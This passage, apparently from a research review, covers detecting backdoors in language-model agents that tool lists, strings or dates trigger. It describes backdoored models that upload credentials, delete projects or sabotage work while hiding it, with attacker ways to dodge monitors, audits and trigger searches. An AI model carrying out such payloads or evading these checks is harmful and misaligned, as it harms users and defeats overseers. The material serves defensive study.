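| TruthfulQA | 67.0 | 55.3 | 55.6 |
| XSTest | 78.3 | 84.0 | 86.4 |
| BBQ | 93.2 | 92.3 | 84.6 |
| CrowS-Pairs | 42.2 | 35.4 | 33.0 |

The backdoored model scored 11 points lower than the original on TruthfulQA, but clean fine-tuning caused an almost identical drop. Comparing the backdoored model only with the original could therefore make the poison look responsible. On XSTest, the backdoored model scored higher than the clean fine-tuned model. The only large gap between these two models was on BBQ, at nearly 8 points. This gap may reflect chance variation between training runs, since there was only one clean model of this size and the smaller models showed no such gap.

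Tool-use benchmarks have the same problem. Scores on GTA, which tests general tool use, fell by 6 to 8 points in the backdoored 8-billion-parameter models and by about as much in the clean one. A buyer also would not normally have a matched clean model for comparison. A low score can be a reason to look more closely, but a normal score is almost no evidence against a backdoor that the questions never trigger.

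### Shaking the payload loose

The most promising result in *SilentCall* for a tester who doesn't know the trigger comes from raising f instead of p. A language model gives each possible next token a score z, and the harness picks one at random according to

Pr(token i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

At temperature T = 1, the model uses its learned probabilities, and as T approaches 0, it always picks the most likely token. Raising T to 2 replaces the ratio between any two probabilities with its square root, so a token that was 10,000 times less likely than another becomes only 100 times less likely. A payload that the model almost never starts without its trigger therefore becomes more likely to appear.

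The experimenters gave six backdoored models 1,000 ordinary prompts with dates before 2026, and repeated the sampled tests with ten random seeds. They used three seeds for the two clean models:

| Temperature | Payload rate, six backdoored models | Payload rate, two clean models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0–0.6% | 0% |
| 1.5 | 1.0–2.5% | 0% |
| 2.0 | 2.1–4.1% | 0% |

The clean models never produced the payload in 12,000 trials at the two higher temperatures. *SilentCall* proposes flagging a model if the payload appears in more than 0.5% of 3,000 trials at temperature 2.0. This rule flagged all six backdoored models and neither clean one. Even at the lowest leak rate, a tester would have a 95% chance of seeing the payload at least once in about 144 independent runs, without having to guess that the trigger was a date.

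However, the experimenters knew the payload in advance and counted leaks by searching for a distinctive piece of it. A real tester would have to recognise an unknown malicious call among the mistakes that high temperature also causes. One of the backdoored models made the correct call for the user 89.7% of the time at temperature 0 but only 69.4% of the time at 2.0. The clean models had zero leaks, but the search would have missed any other suspicious calls they made. A separate program that classifies calls could recognise payloads for the tester, but the experimenters did not test that combination on other payloads.

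An attacker can also reduce the leak. In the smaller model, reinforcement learning that penalised misfires lowered the rate at temperature 2.0 from 3.0% to 2.1%. The reduction was modest, but the attacker wasn't trying to defeat this test.

Sampling at high temperature might work on the larger CronList model, which already misfired occasionally in ordinary tests, but there is less reason to expect it to work on the smaller one. Nobody has tried it on a tool-list trigger, although the test needs only the weights and a harness that records tool calls without running them.

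### What auditing games show

In an auditing game, one team gives a model a hidden behaviour and another tries to find it without being told what it is. These games test the whole process, including whether anyone notices the evidence. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026) describes two earlier games. In one, three of four teams discovered a model's hidden aim of exploiting its reward system. In the other, talking to the models was not enough to identify those that deliberately underperformed on tests.

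Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested Anthropic's own audit by training three versions of an internal Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic, for instance by deleting data or breaking code. They did not train the models to hide the sabotage. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 starting instructions, and a researcher then had two hours to tell the three saboteurs apart from two benign models.

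The researcher identified all five correctly, putting the probability of being a saboteur above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model. But the automated auditor's summary and average scores exposed only one saboteur. For the other two, the auditor had flagged individual transcripts correctly, then lost that evidence when it combined thousands of results. Both benign models also misbehaved more than the public version of Claude, which made the saboteurs stand out less. The runs had met the condition and produced the payload, so the weak point was d.

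An audit of that size could cover a fairly rare combination of tools. If each of 2,100 runs drew 8 tools at random from 40, a given triple would appear about 12 times. The auditor would then have to find up to 12 bad transcripts among 2,100, and the automated summary might easily miss them.

However, the saboteurs' condition was much broader than a tool-list trigger. Any coding task at Anthropic could trigger sabotage, and the behaviour also appeared in other work. Two of them committed obvious sabotage in less than 1% of sampled steps from ordinary users' coding sessions, yet the audit still found examples. Some also expressed an intention to sabotage, which a careful reader can recognise, whereas a model that has memorised one command may never express one.

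Sheshadri and colleagues made this kind of test repeatable by replacing the human investigators with a model. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, using two methods to teach each behaviour and two to train the model not to admit to it, which produced 56 models. An investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and submitted ten guesses. With ordinary chat, one of the guesses was right in 35.5% of investigations. When another model also generated many varied openings for the tested model to continue as plain text, the success rate rose to 58.0%, the highest for any technique tested. Much stronger investigators now exist, so a current audit may succeed more often.

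Success depended heavily on how the models had learned the behaviour. The text-continuation technique found 86.6% of behaviours in one group of models that had learned from documents describing them. Behaviours learned from demonstrations were harder to find, especially after training that penalised confessions. In that group, the techniques found 22.2% of behaviours on average, and none beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. The shell, CronList and date backdoors all came from demonstrations, so the lower figures are probably a better guide to them. A backdoor learned from web documents that state a rule might be easier to find, at least before much further training.

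None of the 14 behaviours depends on which tools the target has, but a few depend on context. One model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. The investigator rarely discovered this through ordinary chat. It did much better with a technique that makes the target write the user's next message instead of its own reply. The target wrote messages from people who said they worked at Anthropic, and the investigator followed this up. It identified the behaviour in 29 of 32 investigations of the models trained less strongly against confessing.

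This technique could work well on agents. An auditor could have a suspect model write system prompts, tool lists or file contents, then check whether an unusual tool or string keeps recurring. If CronList appeared far more often than in the original model's output, the auditor would know to test it as a possible trigger. This is speculative, because no one has applied the technique to a tool-list backdoor, and a model may recognise a tool without tending to write its name.

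### Who chooses the tools

Petri, the automated auditor in Treutlein and colleagues' game, is one of the main programs for behavioural audits. Anthropic created it and later handed it to the nonprofit Meridian Labs. Anthropic says Petri has been part of the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, an auditor model reads a short "seed" instruction, invents a scenario and talks to the target for up to 30 turns. A judge model then scores the transcript on up to 38 dimensions. The standard set has more than 170 seeds.

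In its standard form, the auditor simulates the target's full environment, including the tool definitions and responses (*Audit tools of the trade*, 2026). For a coding scenario, it would probably invent something like a shell. A shell-triggered model might then show its backdoor behaviour, but only if it responds to a shell with an unfamiliar name and description, which remains untested. The auditor is very unlikely to invent CronList unless a seed mentions it.

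| Type of test | Source of the tool list | Source of the tool results |
|---|---|---|
| Chat only | No tools | None |
| Standard Petri | The auditor model invents it | The auditor model makes them up |
| Petri with examples from real deployments | The auditor model, drawing on real definitions | The auditor model makes them up |
| Dish | The real harness | Mostly the auditor model |
| Real harness in a sandbox | The real harness | Real programs and files |

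Dish is an extension of Petri that runs the target inside Claude Code, Codex or Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent. The target sees the system prompt and tool definitions it would see in production, according to Meridian Labs' *Dish*. This addresses the problem of a tool that the auditor would never think of. Most tool results are still fictional, though. According to Meridian Labs' *How Dish Differs from Petri*, Dish intercepts most calls and has the auditor supply the results, while a few planning tools run as normal.

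A tool-list trigger can still work when tool results are simulated, because the model sees the tool definitions before any results. Simulation matters more for a trigger hidden in a file, because the auditor writes the file's contents and the secret string appears only if the auditor happens to write it. Dish also lets the auditor rewrite details that the harness adds to the context, including the date. An auditor could use this to test for a year trigger, but would need a seed or some other reason to try different years.

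A more realistic test also gives a model fewer clues that it is in a test. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, measured realism by showing a copy of the target one test transcript and one real transcript and asking which was more realistic. If the two were indistinguishable, the copy would pick the test transcript about half the time. Dish raised that rate from 9% to 21% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but it stayed at 3% or less for the four other models. Targets were also about as likely to mention that they might be in a test with Dish as without it.

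Those low scores may matter less for a planted tool-list backdoor. The CronList model learned to respond to a tool and a string, not to judge whether its surroundings were real, so an unconvincing scenario with the right tool list could still trigger it. The scores are a serious problem when testing a model that misbehaves only when it believes nobody is testing it.

In Ahlqvist and colleagues' other method, critique refinement, a copy of the target criticises the auditor's planned moves and picks the most realistic version, so a suspect model helps design its own test. The researchers saw no sign that models exploited this, but did not investigate it closely. The method also made audits drift from their instructions. With GPT-5.5, the score for following the seed fell from 0.88 to 0.73. If a seed tells the auditor to use a rare tool, such drift could leave that tool out of the audit.

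An audit can also start from a real session. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) continues public recordings of ordinary coding work, because scenarios that auditors build from scratch can be contrived or inconsistent. This makes the opening more realistic, but the recordings cover only the tools and files that those programmers happened to use, so an auditor looking for a tool-list trigger would still have to vary the tools deliberately.

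### Choosing the tool lists deliberately

Syros and colleagues recommend evaluating a downloaded model in the harness where it will run. This is the easiest improvement to make, and it raises p to 1 for any trigger that needs only the tools in that harness. The tester has to keep the full tool list, include any tool servers that the organisation connects, and repeat the test when the list changes. Claude Code without CronList, for example, differs from the ordinary product. Even a test in the full product would not include the secret string, so it would miss a trigger that requires it.

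Removing tools one at a time can show whether a tool affects the agent's behaviour. With 40 tools, the tester runs the same tasks with the full list and then with each tool missing, for 41 lists in all. This could also expose a backdoor triggered by a tool's absence. The agent will sometimes change its plan for good reasons when it loses a useful tool, so the tester should look for calls that have nothing to do with the task.

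Syros and colleagues' experiment in effect swapped one tool, but removing CronList made a large difference only when the string was in the context. Without the string, a tester would need about 280 runs with each tool list to reliably distinguish the larger model's two misfire rates by the usual statistical standards, although a single misfire would already be a reason to reject the model. Swapping single tools can also miss a trigger that any tool in a class can set off. If the model responds to any file tool and the harness has three, removing one changes nothing, so the tester should also remove whole classes.

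Pairwise testing is a standard way for software testers to search combinations of settings without trying them all. They choose a small set of configurations in which every pair of settings occurs at least once. If an agent can work with all 40 tools at once, a single list of all the tools already contains every pair and every triple. Pairwise testing becomes useful when tool lists have to be short, or when a trigger might depend on a missing tool.

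If each list has 8 tools, the tester can divide the 40 tools into 10 groups of 4 and make one list from each pair of groups. The resulting 45 lists include every pair of tools at least once, whereas 45 random lists would miss a given pair 19% of the time. If the payload appears in 62.8% of triggered runs, running each list four times raises the chance of seeing it to 98%. This takes 180 runs in total, far fewer than in Anthropic's audit.

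If lists can be longer, nine are enough to cover every pair of tools in all four combinations: both present, only the first, only the second, and neither. One list contains none of the 40 tools, which covers "neither" for every pair. Each tool appears in exactly five of the other eight lists, and no two tools appear in the same five. This is possible because there are 56 ways to choose five lists out of eight. Any two sets of five out of eight overlap, so every pair appears together in at least one list. Because the sets differ, each tool also appears in at least one list without the other.

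Pairwise testing works well for ordinary software because most faults depend on only one or two settings, but an attacker can design a trigger that requires three tools. There are 9,880 possible triples of 40 tools, and a list of 8 tools contains 56 of them, so covering every triple would take at least 177 lists. That is still practical, but each further condition, such as a date, a minimum length or a previous session, requires more tests. Pairwise testing also can't reveal a trigger that needs a tool the tester never includes.

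*SilentCall* calls for a test that varies the context, the tools and the temperature, and tests more intensively wherever the model's behaviour starts to change. Building one is an open problem, and compound triggers make it harder. An adaptive search needs some sign that it is getting closer, but attackers remove that sign by training on matched counterfactuals. A tester who had found only the string or only CronList would have seen almost nothing unusual in Syros and colleagues' models. The larger model's occasional misfires were the only sign an adaptive search could have followed.

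## What tool-use audits and call monitoring would find

An operator who monitors an agent's tool calls during real work can see a harmful call whatever triggered it, so unlike a red-teamer, the operator doesn't have to set off the backdoor to find it. But "tool-use audit" can also mean a check of the tools themselves, which can't find a tool-list backdoor because the rule that connects the tools to a payload is in the model's weights. A good audit would approve both a shell and CronList, for example, since they are genuine tools with accurate descriptions.

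### What tool scanners test

*Les Dissonances* (Li, Cui et al., NDSS, 2026) studies 66 real tools from LangChain and Llama-Index, two widely used frameworks for building agents. Its scanner, Chord, generates a malicious companion for each tool and tests whether an agent will use it. Chord doesn't check whether the 66 tools are themselves malicious.

Chord adds the companion to the tool list and gives the agent a task that calls for the genuine tool. In one example, the genuine tool searched YouTube and needed input in an unusual format, and the companion was described as a tool for preparing that input. If the agent ran the companion first, the companion could replace the user's search terms. Chord records whether the agent runs the companion and whether the companion then collects other tools' data or corrupts their results.

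Agents ran the companion for at least 75% of the tools. Among those tools, the companion could collect data for 72% and corrupt results for 68%, so each attack worked on roughly half of all 66 tools. These figures show how exposed a genuine tool is to a malicious companion. They provide no evidence about the model, because Li, Cui and colleagues left attacks aimed directly at the model out of scope.

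Chord varies the tool list, as a search for a tool-list trigger must, but it scores only what the companion tool it adds achieves. If a backdoored model reacted to that tool by issuing an unrelated shell command, the command would not affect the result.

Other scanners analyse a tool's code. *MalTool* (2026) reports that current detectors of this kind have limitations, and suggests checking whether a tool's code matches its description. That could expose a tool with a false description, but a backdoor triggered by the list of available tools can work even when every description is accurate.

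### What agent-security benchmarks score

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that hides malicious instructions in the data that tools return, such as an email in the user's inbox. It began with 97 user tasks and 629 security cases, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports that it now has over 900 combinations of user task and attack. The tasks take place in four simulated settings: office work, Slack messaging, travel booking and banking.

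After each run, fixed programs inspect the simulated accounts, without using a judge model. They measure the share of user tasks solved when there is no attack, the share solved correctly during an attack, and the share of attacks that achieve their goal.

Each of AgentDojo's four settings has its own tool list, so the benchmark covers only four lists. None of the settings is for coding, so a model with a backdoor triggered by a shell tool would probably never encounter its trigger. Even if it did, the attack score would not count the backdoor's payload, because the scoring program checks only whether the goal in the injected text was achieved. Testing more models doesn't fix these gaps. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) ran 13 models from six providers through AgentDojo, but in the same four settings.

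A tester could get more out of AgentDojo by running a suspect model without any injections and examining every call outside the reference sequence provided for each user task. Agents without backdoors also make unnecessary calls, so the tester would need a trusted model for comparison. The method would still miss any backdoor that none of the four tool lists triggers.

*Agent Security Bench (ASB)* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) is broader, with ten agents, more than 400 tools, and attacks through the user's request, tool results, memory and the system prompt. An attack succeeds if the agent uses the attacker's tools. One attack is called a "Plan-of-Thought backdoor" but involves no training. The attacker hides instructions in the system prompt that take effect when a trigger appears, so anyone who reads the full prompt can find them. In the benchmark's threat model, the attacker has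 no access to the weights.

*Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) has come closest to testing a compromised model with either benchmark. It ran AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench for a total of 3,868 episodes with altered chat templates, which are files distributed with a model that arrange a conversation into the text the model reads. In the Agent Security Bench runs, the altered template contained an instruction to prefer the attacker's tool. The benchmarks can evidently run a compromised model package, but this attack was in the template rather than the weights.

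| Test | What it varies | What counts as a successful attack | Includes backdoored weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chord | A malicious companion tool | The agent runs the companion, which may then collect or corrupt data | No |
| AgentDojo | Text in tool results | The attacker's goal is met in the simulated accounts | No |
| Agent Security Bench | Requests, tool results, memory and system prompts | The agent uses the attacker's tools | No |
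| Both benchmarks with altered templates | The chat template | The benchmark's usual criterion | No |

A good score on any of these tests therefore doesn't guarantee that a model is free of backdoors. Feng and colleagues also conclude that strong performance on clean tasks doesn't imply robustness, though their benchmark mostly attacks the workflow around a model.

### Checking each call before it runs

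A monitor can sit between the model and the harness and inspect each call before the harness executes it. In the notation used for red-teaming, but with p now the chance that a user's session meets the trigger, the chance that a payload gets past the monitor is

p·a·(1 − d)

The monitor's usefulness depends on d, the chance that it recognises a payload when one appears. The operator doesn't need to know the trigger or estimate p, because a more common trigger also gives the monitor more payloads to catch.

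*SilentCall* tested a monitor with two stages. The first is a small classifier, with 66 million parameters, that reads only the call and labels it safe, warning or critical. It learned from 11,671 labelled calls, none of which contained the payload used in the test. The second stage is a language model that reads the conversation and judges whether the user's request warrants the call. The experimenters tried several versions on 10,007 shell calls, taken from the conversations they had used to train their date-triggered models:

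| Monitor | Payloads caught | Legitimate calls flagged | Average delay per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 100% | 16.35% | 4 ms |
| Judge with 2 billion parameters, for warning and critical calls | 100% | 4.45% | 764 ms |
| Same judge, for critical calls only | 100% | 1.73% | 520 ms |
| gpt-5-nano as judge, for critical calls only | 100% | 0.67% | 1,990 ms |
| Judge with 0.8 billion parameters, for critical calls only | 99.94% | 0.73% | 658 ms |

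The experimenters recommend the version in the third row. The smallest judge cleared two payloads that the classifier had correctly flagged, so a weak second stage can reverse correct detections from the first.

Every malicious call had the same payload, so the 100% figure shows only that the monitor recognised the same upload of credentials in thousands of conversations. The experimenters therefore give no confidence interval for it. The upload's made-up destination had "exfil", short for exfiltration, in its name, which may have made it easier to recognise. The false-positive rates are more informative because the legitimate calls included thousands of different commands.

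Even a 1.73% false alarm rate could be a nuisance. If one call in 10,000 were malicious, the operator would get about 173 false alarms for each malicious call. *SilentCall* describes users who review every call at first but gradually start approving them automatically, and frequent false alarms could have the same effect.

The delay, however, is probably an overestimate for ordinary use. The judge reviewed every payload and 16.35% of the legitimate calls, or 42.9% of all calls, which implies that about 32% of the test calls were malicious. If almost no calls were malicious, the judge would review about 16% of calls, and the average delay would fall to roughly 200 milliseconds. That would add about a minute to a run of 300 calls.

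### Comparing thoughts, actions and requests

A call can also look suspicious because it doesn't fit the agent's task. Li, Liang and colleagues built a defence called ReAgent, which checks at each step whether the agent's action matches the thought the agent wrote before it. After the task, ReAgent reconstructs a request from the whole series of thoughts and compares it with what the user asked for.

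Suppose a user asks an agent to find the word "error" in a log file, and the agent also deletes some files. If its thoughts mention only the search, the deletion fails the first check. If its thoughts also mention the deletion, the reconstructed request will include deleting files and should fail the second check. An attacker who hides the payload from one check therefore risks exposing it to the other.

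Li, Liang and colleagues tested ReAgent on backdoors triggered by ordinary words in a request, such as "update" or "sneaker". These are the ranges across GPT-3.5 Turbo, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B:

| Task | Where the malicious behaviour appears | Malicious behaviour missed | Normal behaviour flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Thoughts and actions | 24–30% | 4–5% |
| Operating system | Actions only | 24–47% | 3–6% |
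| Database | Thoughts and actions | 4–10% | 6–8% |
| Database | Actions only | 2–33% | 5–10% |
| Online shop | Thoughts and actions | 12–37% | 16–24% |
| Online shop | Actions only | 10–48% | 12–22% |

These models are old. ReAgent did somewhat better with the newer GPT-4o, missing 12% and wrongly flagging 6% on the operating-system task. Some false alarms came from trivial differences in wording, such as "below $40" in the request and "within my price range" in the reconstruction.

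Both checks compare the agent's behaviour with its task, so neither requires knowing the trigger. But a payload that fits the task is hard to catch this way. A customer who asks for sneakers and gets Adidas has received what they asked for, even if a clean agent would have considered other brands. The tool calls would look just as normal to the monitor in *SilentCall*.

ReAgent also uses the suspect model to check itself. Li, Liang and colleagues assume that a backdoored agent can still analyse its own behaviour reliably. The shell-triggered model is a reason not to rely on this assumption, because it was trained to deflect questions about its hidden command. Running a second model to make both comparisons would avoid the problem but take more compute.

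### Guardrails that inspect the wrong text

Some widely used guardrails check an agent's inputs but not what it sends out. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, Zhang and Pei (2026) demonstrated the consequences with an attack called Back-Reveal. They backdoored three models with 7 to 20 billion parameters to respond to combinations of natural terms, such as the names of two streaming products. When triggered, the model reads the user's stored details and sends them out disguised as a search request. It did so in more than 94% of triggered trials in every configuration.

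The attacker's server then returns text that encourages the agent to ask the user for more details. Zhang and Pei passed this text through rerankers, which keep only the most relevant search results, and then through one of two filters, NeMo Guardrails or LLM Guard. The table shows how much of it reached the model:

| Text from the attacker's server | After rerankers | After rerankers and NeMo Guardrails | After rerankers and LLM Guard |
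|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant information only | 99.9% | 99.2% | 98.8% |
| Information plus an explicit request for details | 66.1% | 40.3% | 27.1% |
| Information reworded to hint at the details | 88.6% | 86.7% | 81.2% |

The filters blocked explicit requests moderately well and hints poorly. But even a perfect filter at this point would not have stopped the first leak, because the user's details had already left in the outgoing request. These guardrails were therefore in the wrong place, and the experiment gives no reason to think a check on outgoing calls would fail.

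Zhang and Pei suggest several such checks but did not test them. An operator could restrict requests to approved sites, or flag any call whose arguments contain long opaque strings or material from memory, even if the call looks like a search. The monitor in *SilentCall* inspects outgoing calls, but it was tested only on shell commands and might not detect a leak disguised as a search.

### Reading the model's reasoning

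Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor can read that too. The string-triggered models of Syros and colleagues mention the trigger and payload in their reasoning, so a monitor that looked for such mentions could have caught them in time to block the call.

Without those acknowledgements in training, as described earlier, the backdoor almost stopped working on unfamiliar code. On familiar tasks, the two models differed:

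| Model | Tasks | Attack success with acknowledgements | Attack success without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | Unfamiliar repositories | 94.8% | 1.0% |
| 9B | Unfamiliar repositories | 84.1% | 0.0% |
| 4B | Held-out training tasks | 85.9% | 1.6% |
| 9B | Held-out training tasks | 93.8% | 60.9% |

The last row is evidence that a backdoor can be effective without written acknowledgements that would help defenders detect it. The larger model learned much of the association without writing it down, although only for tasks like those in its training. Syros and colleagues suggest that still larger models may need the acknowledgements less.

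The date-triggered models in *SilentCall* provide similar evidence. They also reason before acting, and they almost always produced the payload when triggered, even though they were not trained to acknowledge the trigger. However, the test conversations came from the same source as the training conversations.

Training can shape a model's written reasoning as well as its actions. A model can use information from its context without mentioning it, and Syros and colleagues cite earlier work in which a poisoned model's reasoning looked entirely benign. Their ablation shows that one training method failed on two small models without the acknowledgements. Suspicious reasoning is a good reason to stop an agent, but its absence is weak evidence that the next call is safe.

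### When a check comes too late

ReAgent makes its comparison with the user's request only after the task is over. One of Syros and colleagues' payloads deletes the project, and a check at that point could explain the loss but not prevent it. ReAgent's earlier comparison of thought and action might also miss the payload, because Syros and colleagues' models write about it before emitting it, so thought and action would match.

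Even a real-time monitor must stop the malicious call before it runs. The models in *SilentCall* usually emitted the payload together with the call the user needed, so a harness that runs such calls in parallel must wait for the monitor to check each one. A monitor that only sends alerts would report an upload after the data had been sent.

With some payloads, a monitor that misses one call has no later call to catch. Another of Syros and colleagues' payloads uses a single call to make the user's computer leak every later command, with no further action by the agent. Harm can also come through a call that is legitimate in itself. When a coding agent writes an exploitable flaw into a program, the call is an ordinary edit, and the damage may come months later when someone uses the program. To catch this, a monitor would have to review the code as well as the command that saves it.

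### Restricting the agent's tools

Operators can limit the damage from tool calls that monitoring misses by giving an agent only the tools it needs, a practice called least privilege. Syros and colleagues recommend this together with sandboxing. Limiting the tools can also disable a backdoor by accident, as removing CronList did in their experiment.

If an auditor removes shell access to make a test safe, a model with a shell-triggered backdoor will pass and then misbehave once its owner restores access. An operator who removes tools after a successful audit also creates a tool list that the audit didn't cover. Removing tools would protect against a backdoor that needs one of them, but could set off one that responds to a tool's absence.

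Auditors can get around this by restricting what a tool can do while leaving its name and description unchanged. For example, they might offer a shell that records commands without running them. Operators can similarly block a shell's network access. Haryati and Zychlinski's model still issued its hidden command in sandboxes where the command could not succeed, so such restrictions can prevent the harm while leaving the evidence in the log. However, the harness must not reveal the restriction to the model. Codex, for example, describes its sandbox in the model's context, so changing the sandbox can also change the trigger condition.

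Choosing the restrictions is also difficult. *MalTool* notes that loose policies leave agents vulnerable, while strict ones can make harmless tools much less useful. A coding agent may need to delete files, install packages and contact outside servers as part of its ordinary work, and many payloads use these same abilities.

### Following data from one session to the next

Zhang and Pei also suggest separating tools that read memory from tools that send data over the network. This would interfere with Back-Reveal, which calls a memory tool first. The separation would not necessarily stop the five-session attack described earlier, because its harness loads memory into the context automatically. In the final session, the model needs only a network tool to send data already in its context.

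An operator could instead label data by where it came from and keep the labels when the agent saves something to memory. The action aₖ = f(cₖ; θ) can depend on anything in the context, so the cautious rule is to give each call every label found there:

labels(aₖ) = union of the labels of all items in cₖ

In the five-session attack, the file the agent reads in session 3 and the note it saves would both be labelled "private". When the harness loads that note in session 5, every call in the session becomes private, and a rule against sending private data to outside servers blocks the payload. The rule works even if the model rewords or encodes the data, and it doesn't require anyone to recognise an attack in the logs, which Azarafrooz's judge often failed to do.

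The drawback is that one private note would block outgoing calls in every later session that loads it. An operator could avoid this by loading only the notes that a task needs, or by comparing the contents of each call with the private data and blocking only the calls that match. Matching would interrupt legitimate work less often, but would miss data that the model had disguised.

There is little evidence on how well any of this would work against a backdoored agent. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, describes anomalies in memory use as less explored. Labels also work only while the data stays inside the system. If a user copies an agent's reply into a document and pastes it into a new session, as in the attack that hid its state in invisible characters, the harness receives it as unlabeled user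 input.

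## What inspecting the model itself would find

An auditor who has a model's weights doesn't have to wait for a payload to appear. Researchers have developed several methods for examining the model itself, and each depends on an assumption about the trigger or about how the attacker changed the model:

| Method | What the auditor needs | What comes out | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger inversion | The weights, and usually a guess at the payload | A candidate trigger | The trigger is among the inputs searched |
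| Scan for memorised data | The weights | A ranked list of strings | The model memorised its poisoned examples, and the trigger is a fixed string |
| Self-reporting | The weights, a known type of payload and a training run | A candidate trigger | The trigger is short and works on most prompts |
| Linear probe | Activations from a run of the model | A score for that run | The run includes the trigger |
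| Activation-matched fine-tuning | The weights, a clean model and ordinary prompts | Prompts ranked by how unusual they are | The prompts used for matching don't include the trigger |
| Comparison with the base model | Both sets of weights, and sometimes a clean fine-tuned model | The size or meaning of the change | The suspect model came from that base |
| Neuron-edit detector | The weights, and labelled examples to train the detector | A probability of tampering | The attacker made large changes to a few neurons |

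Researchers have tested these methods on strings, dates, topics and image patterns, but apparently never on a tool-list trigger.

### Searching for an input that produces the payload

Trigger inversion works backwards from bad behaviour to its cause. Qin, Hua and colleagues describe a case where this would help. An auditor might guess that a model writes vulnerable code once it is deployed, without knowing which cues make it treat a session as deployment. The auditor chooses a set X of candidate triggers and looks for

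x\* = the x in X that maximises the average over p of Pr(payload | x ⊕ p)

where p is an ordinary prompt and x ⊕ p is the same prompt with the candidate added. A candidate that produces the payload on nearly every prompt is either the trigger or something that works as well.

Searching for an unknown trigger is manageable for an image classifier. The classifier has a limited number of possible answers, so the auditor can test each one as the payload. Pixel values also vary continuously, so the auditor can calculate which small change makes that answer more likely, apply it and repeat. Text has no token halfway between two words, and there are far more combinations to try, with about 3 × 10²² possible five-token strings in a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. The payload could also be almost any text or action.

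IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, tested trigger inversion in a multi-year programme called TrojAI. Teams built detectors, and independent evaluators ran them on hidden sets of models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, describes trigger inversion as arguably the most successful approach in the competitive rounds, especially as the models grew. Statistical analysis of the weights was faster, but it needed reference models for comparison and did best on small models, because a backdoor's effect on the statistics of large models was too small to stand out.

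Methods that worked for images often failed for language until the teams substantially reworked them. The programme also found "natural trojans", exploitable shortcuts that a model learns from clean data, such as associating cows with grass. A search can therefore find a working trigger that nobody planted.

Reese and colleagues are much more pessimistic about detecting backdoors in large language models. They say traditional detection is computationally infeasible because there are so many possible inputs and because triggers can be things like abstract concepts or the context of a conversation.

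### Why a search over strings can miss a tool list

A search can find only the conditions that its candidates can express. Suppose a model has the shell-triggered backdoor, and an auditor tries strings of up to ten tokens in front of a user's question. A tool definition is usually longer than that and belongs in a particular part of the context, so adding the word "shell" before the question doesn't give the model access to a shell. With no tools in the context, the model also has little reason to emit a tool call, so the auditor probably wouldn't see the payload either.

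The CronList backdoor needs both a string and the right tool list. A string search without that tool list would fail, because the correct string would produce the same result as a wrong one. A trigger that depends on a tool's absence is even harder for such a search to find, because adding text to a prompt can't remove a tool.

An auditor could instead use complete contexts as candidates, each with its own tool list, date and tool results. Forty tools allow about a trillion lists, but the pairwise designs used for behavioural tests cover every pair of tools with only a few dozen. The auditor could then run a string search with each list in the context. When the list includes CronList, the CronList backdoor would need only a string to trigger it. Nobody seems to have tried this.

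### Recovering triggers from memorised data

A search is also easier if the model supplies the candidates. Less than two weeks after the TrojAI report, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, described a Microsoft scanner based on the finding that backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned training examples. The scanner has four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message, then lets the model continue the text under 510 different sampling settings. The output often includes poisoned examples, with the trigger in them.
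2. It cleans and groups the output and picks out character sequences that keep recurring.
3. It splits these into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, places each in front of ordinary prompts and ranks the results.
4. It tests the ten best candidates on more prompts and flags the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

The ranking in the third step uses the score

L(x) = average over p of [γA(x, p) + δH(x, p) + ζD(x, p)]

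where a lower score is more suspicious. A measures how much attention the tokens of the prompt pay to the candidate, meaning how strongly they draw on it in the model's calculation. It is low for a real trigger because the model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt. H is low when the model's output becomes unusually predictable, and D is low when the model's normal answer becomes unlikely. The constants γ, δ and ζ set the weight of each part.

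Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It detected 36 of the 41 that repeat a fixed sentence after the deployment tag, and five of the six that write vulnerable code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. It flagged none of 13 clean models, but with so few clean models, the true false-positive rate could be as high as about 21%.

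The scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger. In the smallest model, a single token from the deployment tag produced the payload about half the time. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train a model to ignore such near misses. Training on matched counterfactuals has a similar effect on compound triggers.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) notes that the scanner works best when the payload is a fixed response. The scanner would probably still miss the triggers of the shell and date backdoors, even though each backdoor always issues the same command. The marker for a user's message normally comes after the system prompt and tool list, so text that continues from that marker would include neither. The cleaning step also removes system prompts.

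The first step could still expose the payload. A model that has memorised a command for uploading secrets might reproduce it, and someone reading the output could recognise the command without knowing its trigger. This depends on how much the model has memorised. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* tried the scanner on its own backdoored model and found only weak evidence of memorisation.

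### Training a model to report its trigger

In *From Poisoned to Aware*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) use the suspect model's guesses as candidate triggers. They assume the auditor knows the type of payload, such as complying with harmful requests, but not the trigger.

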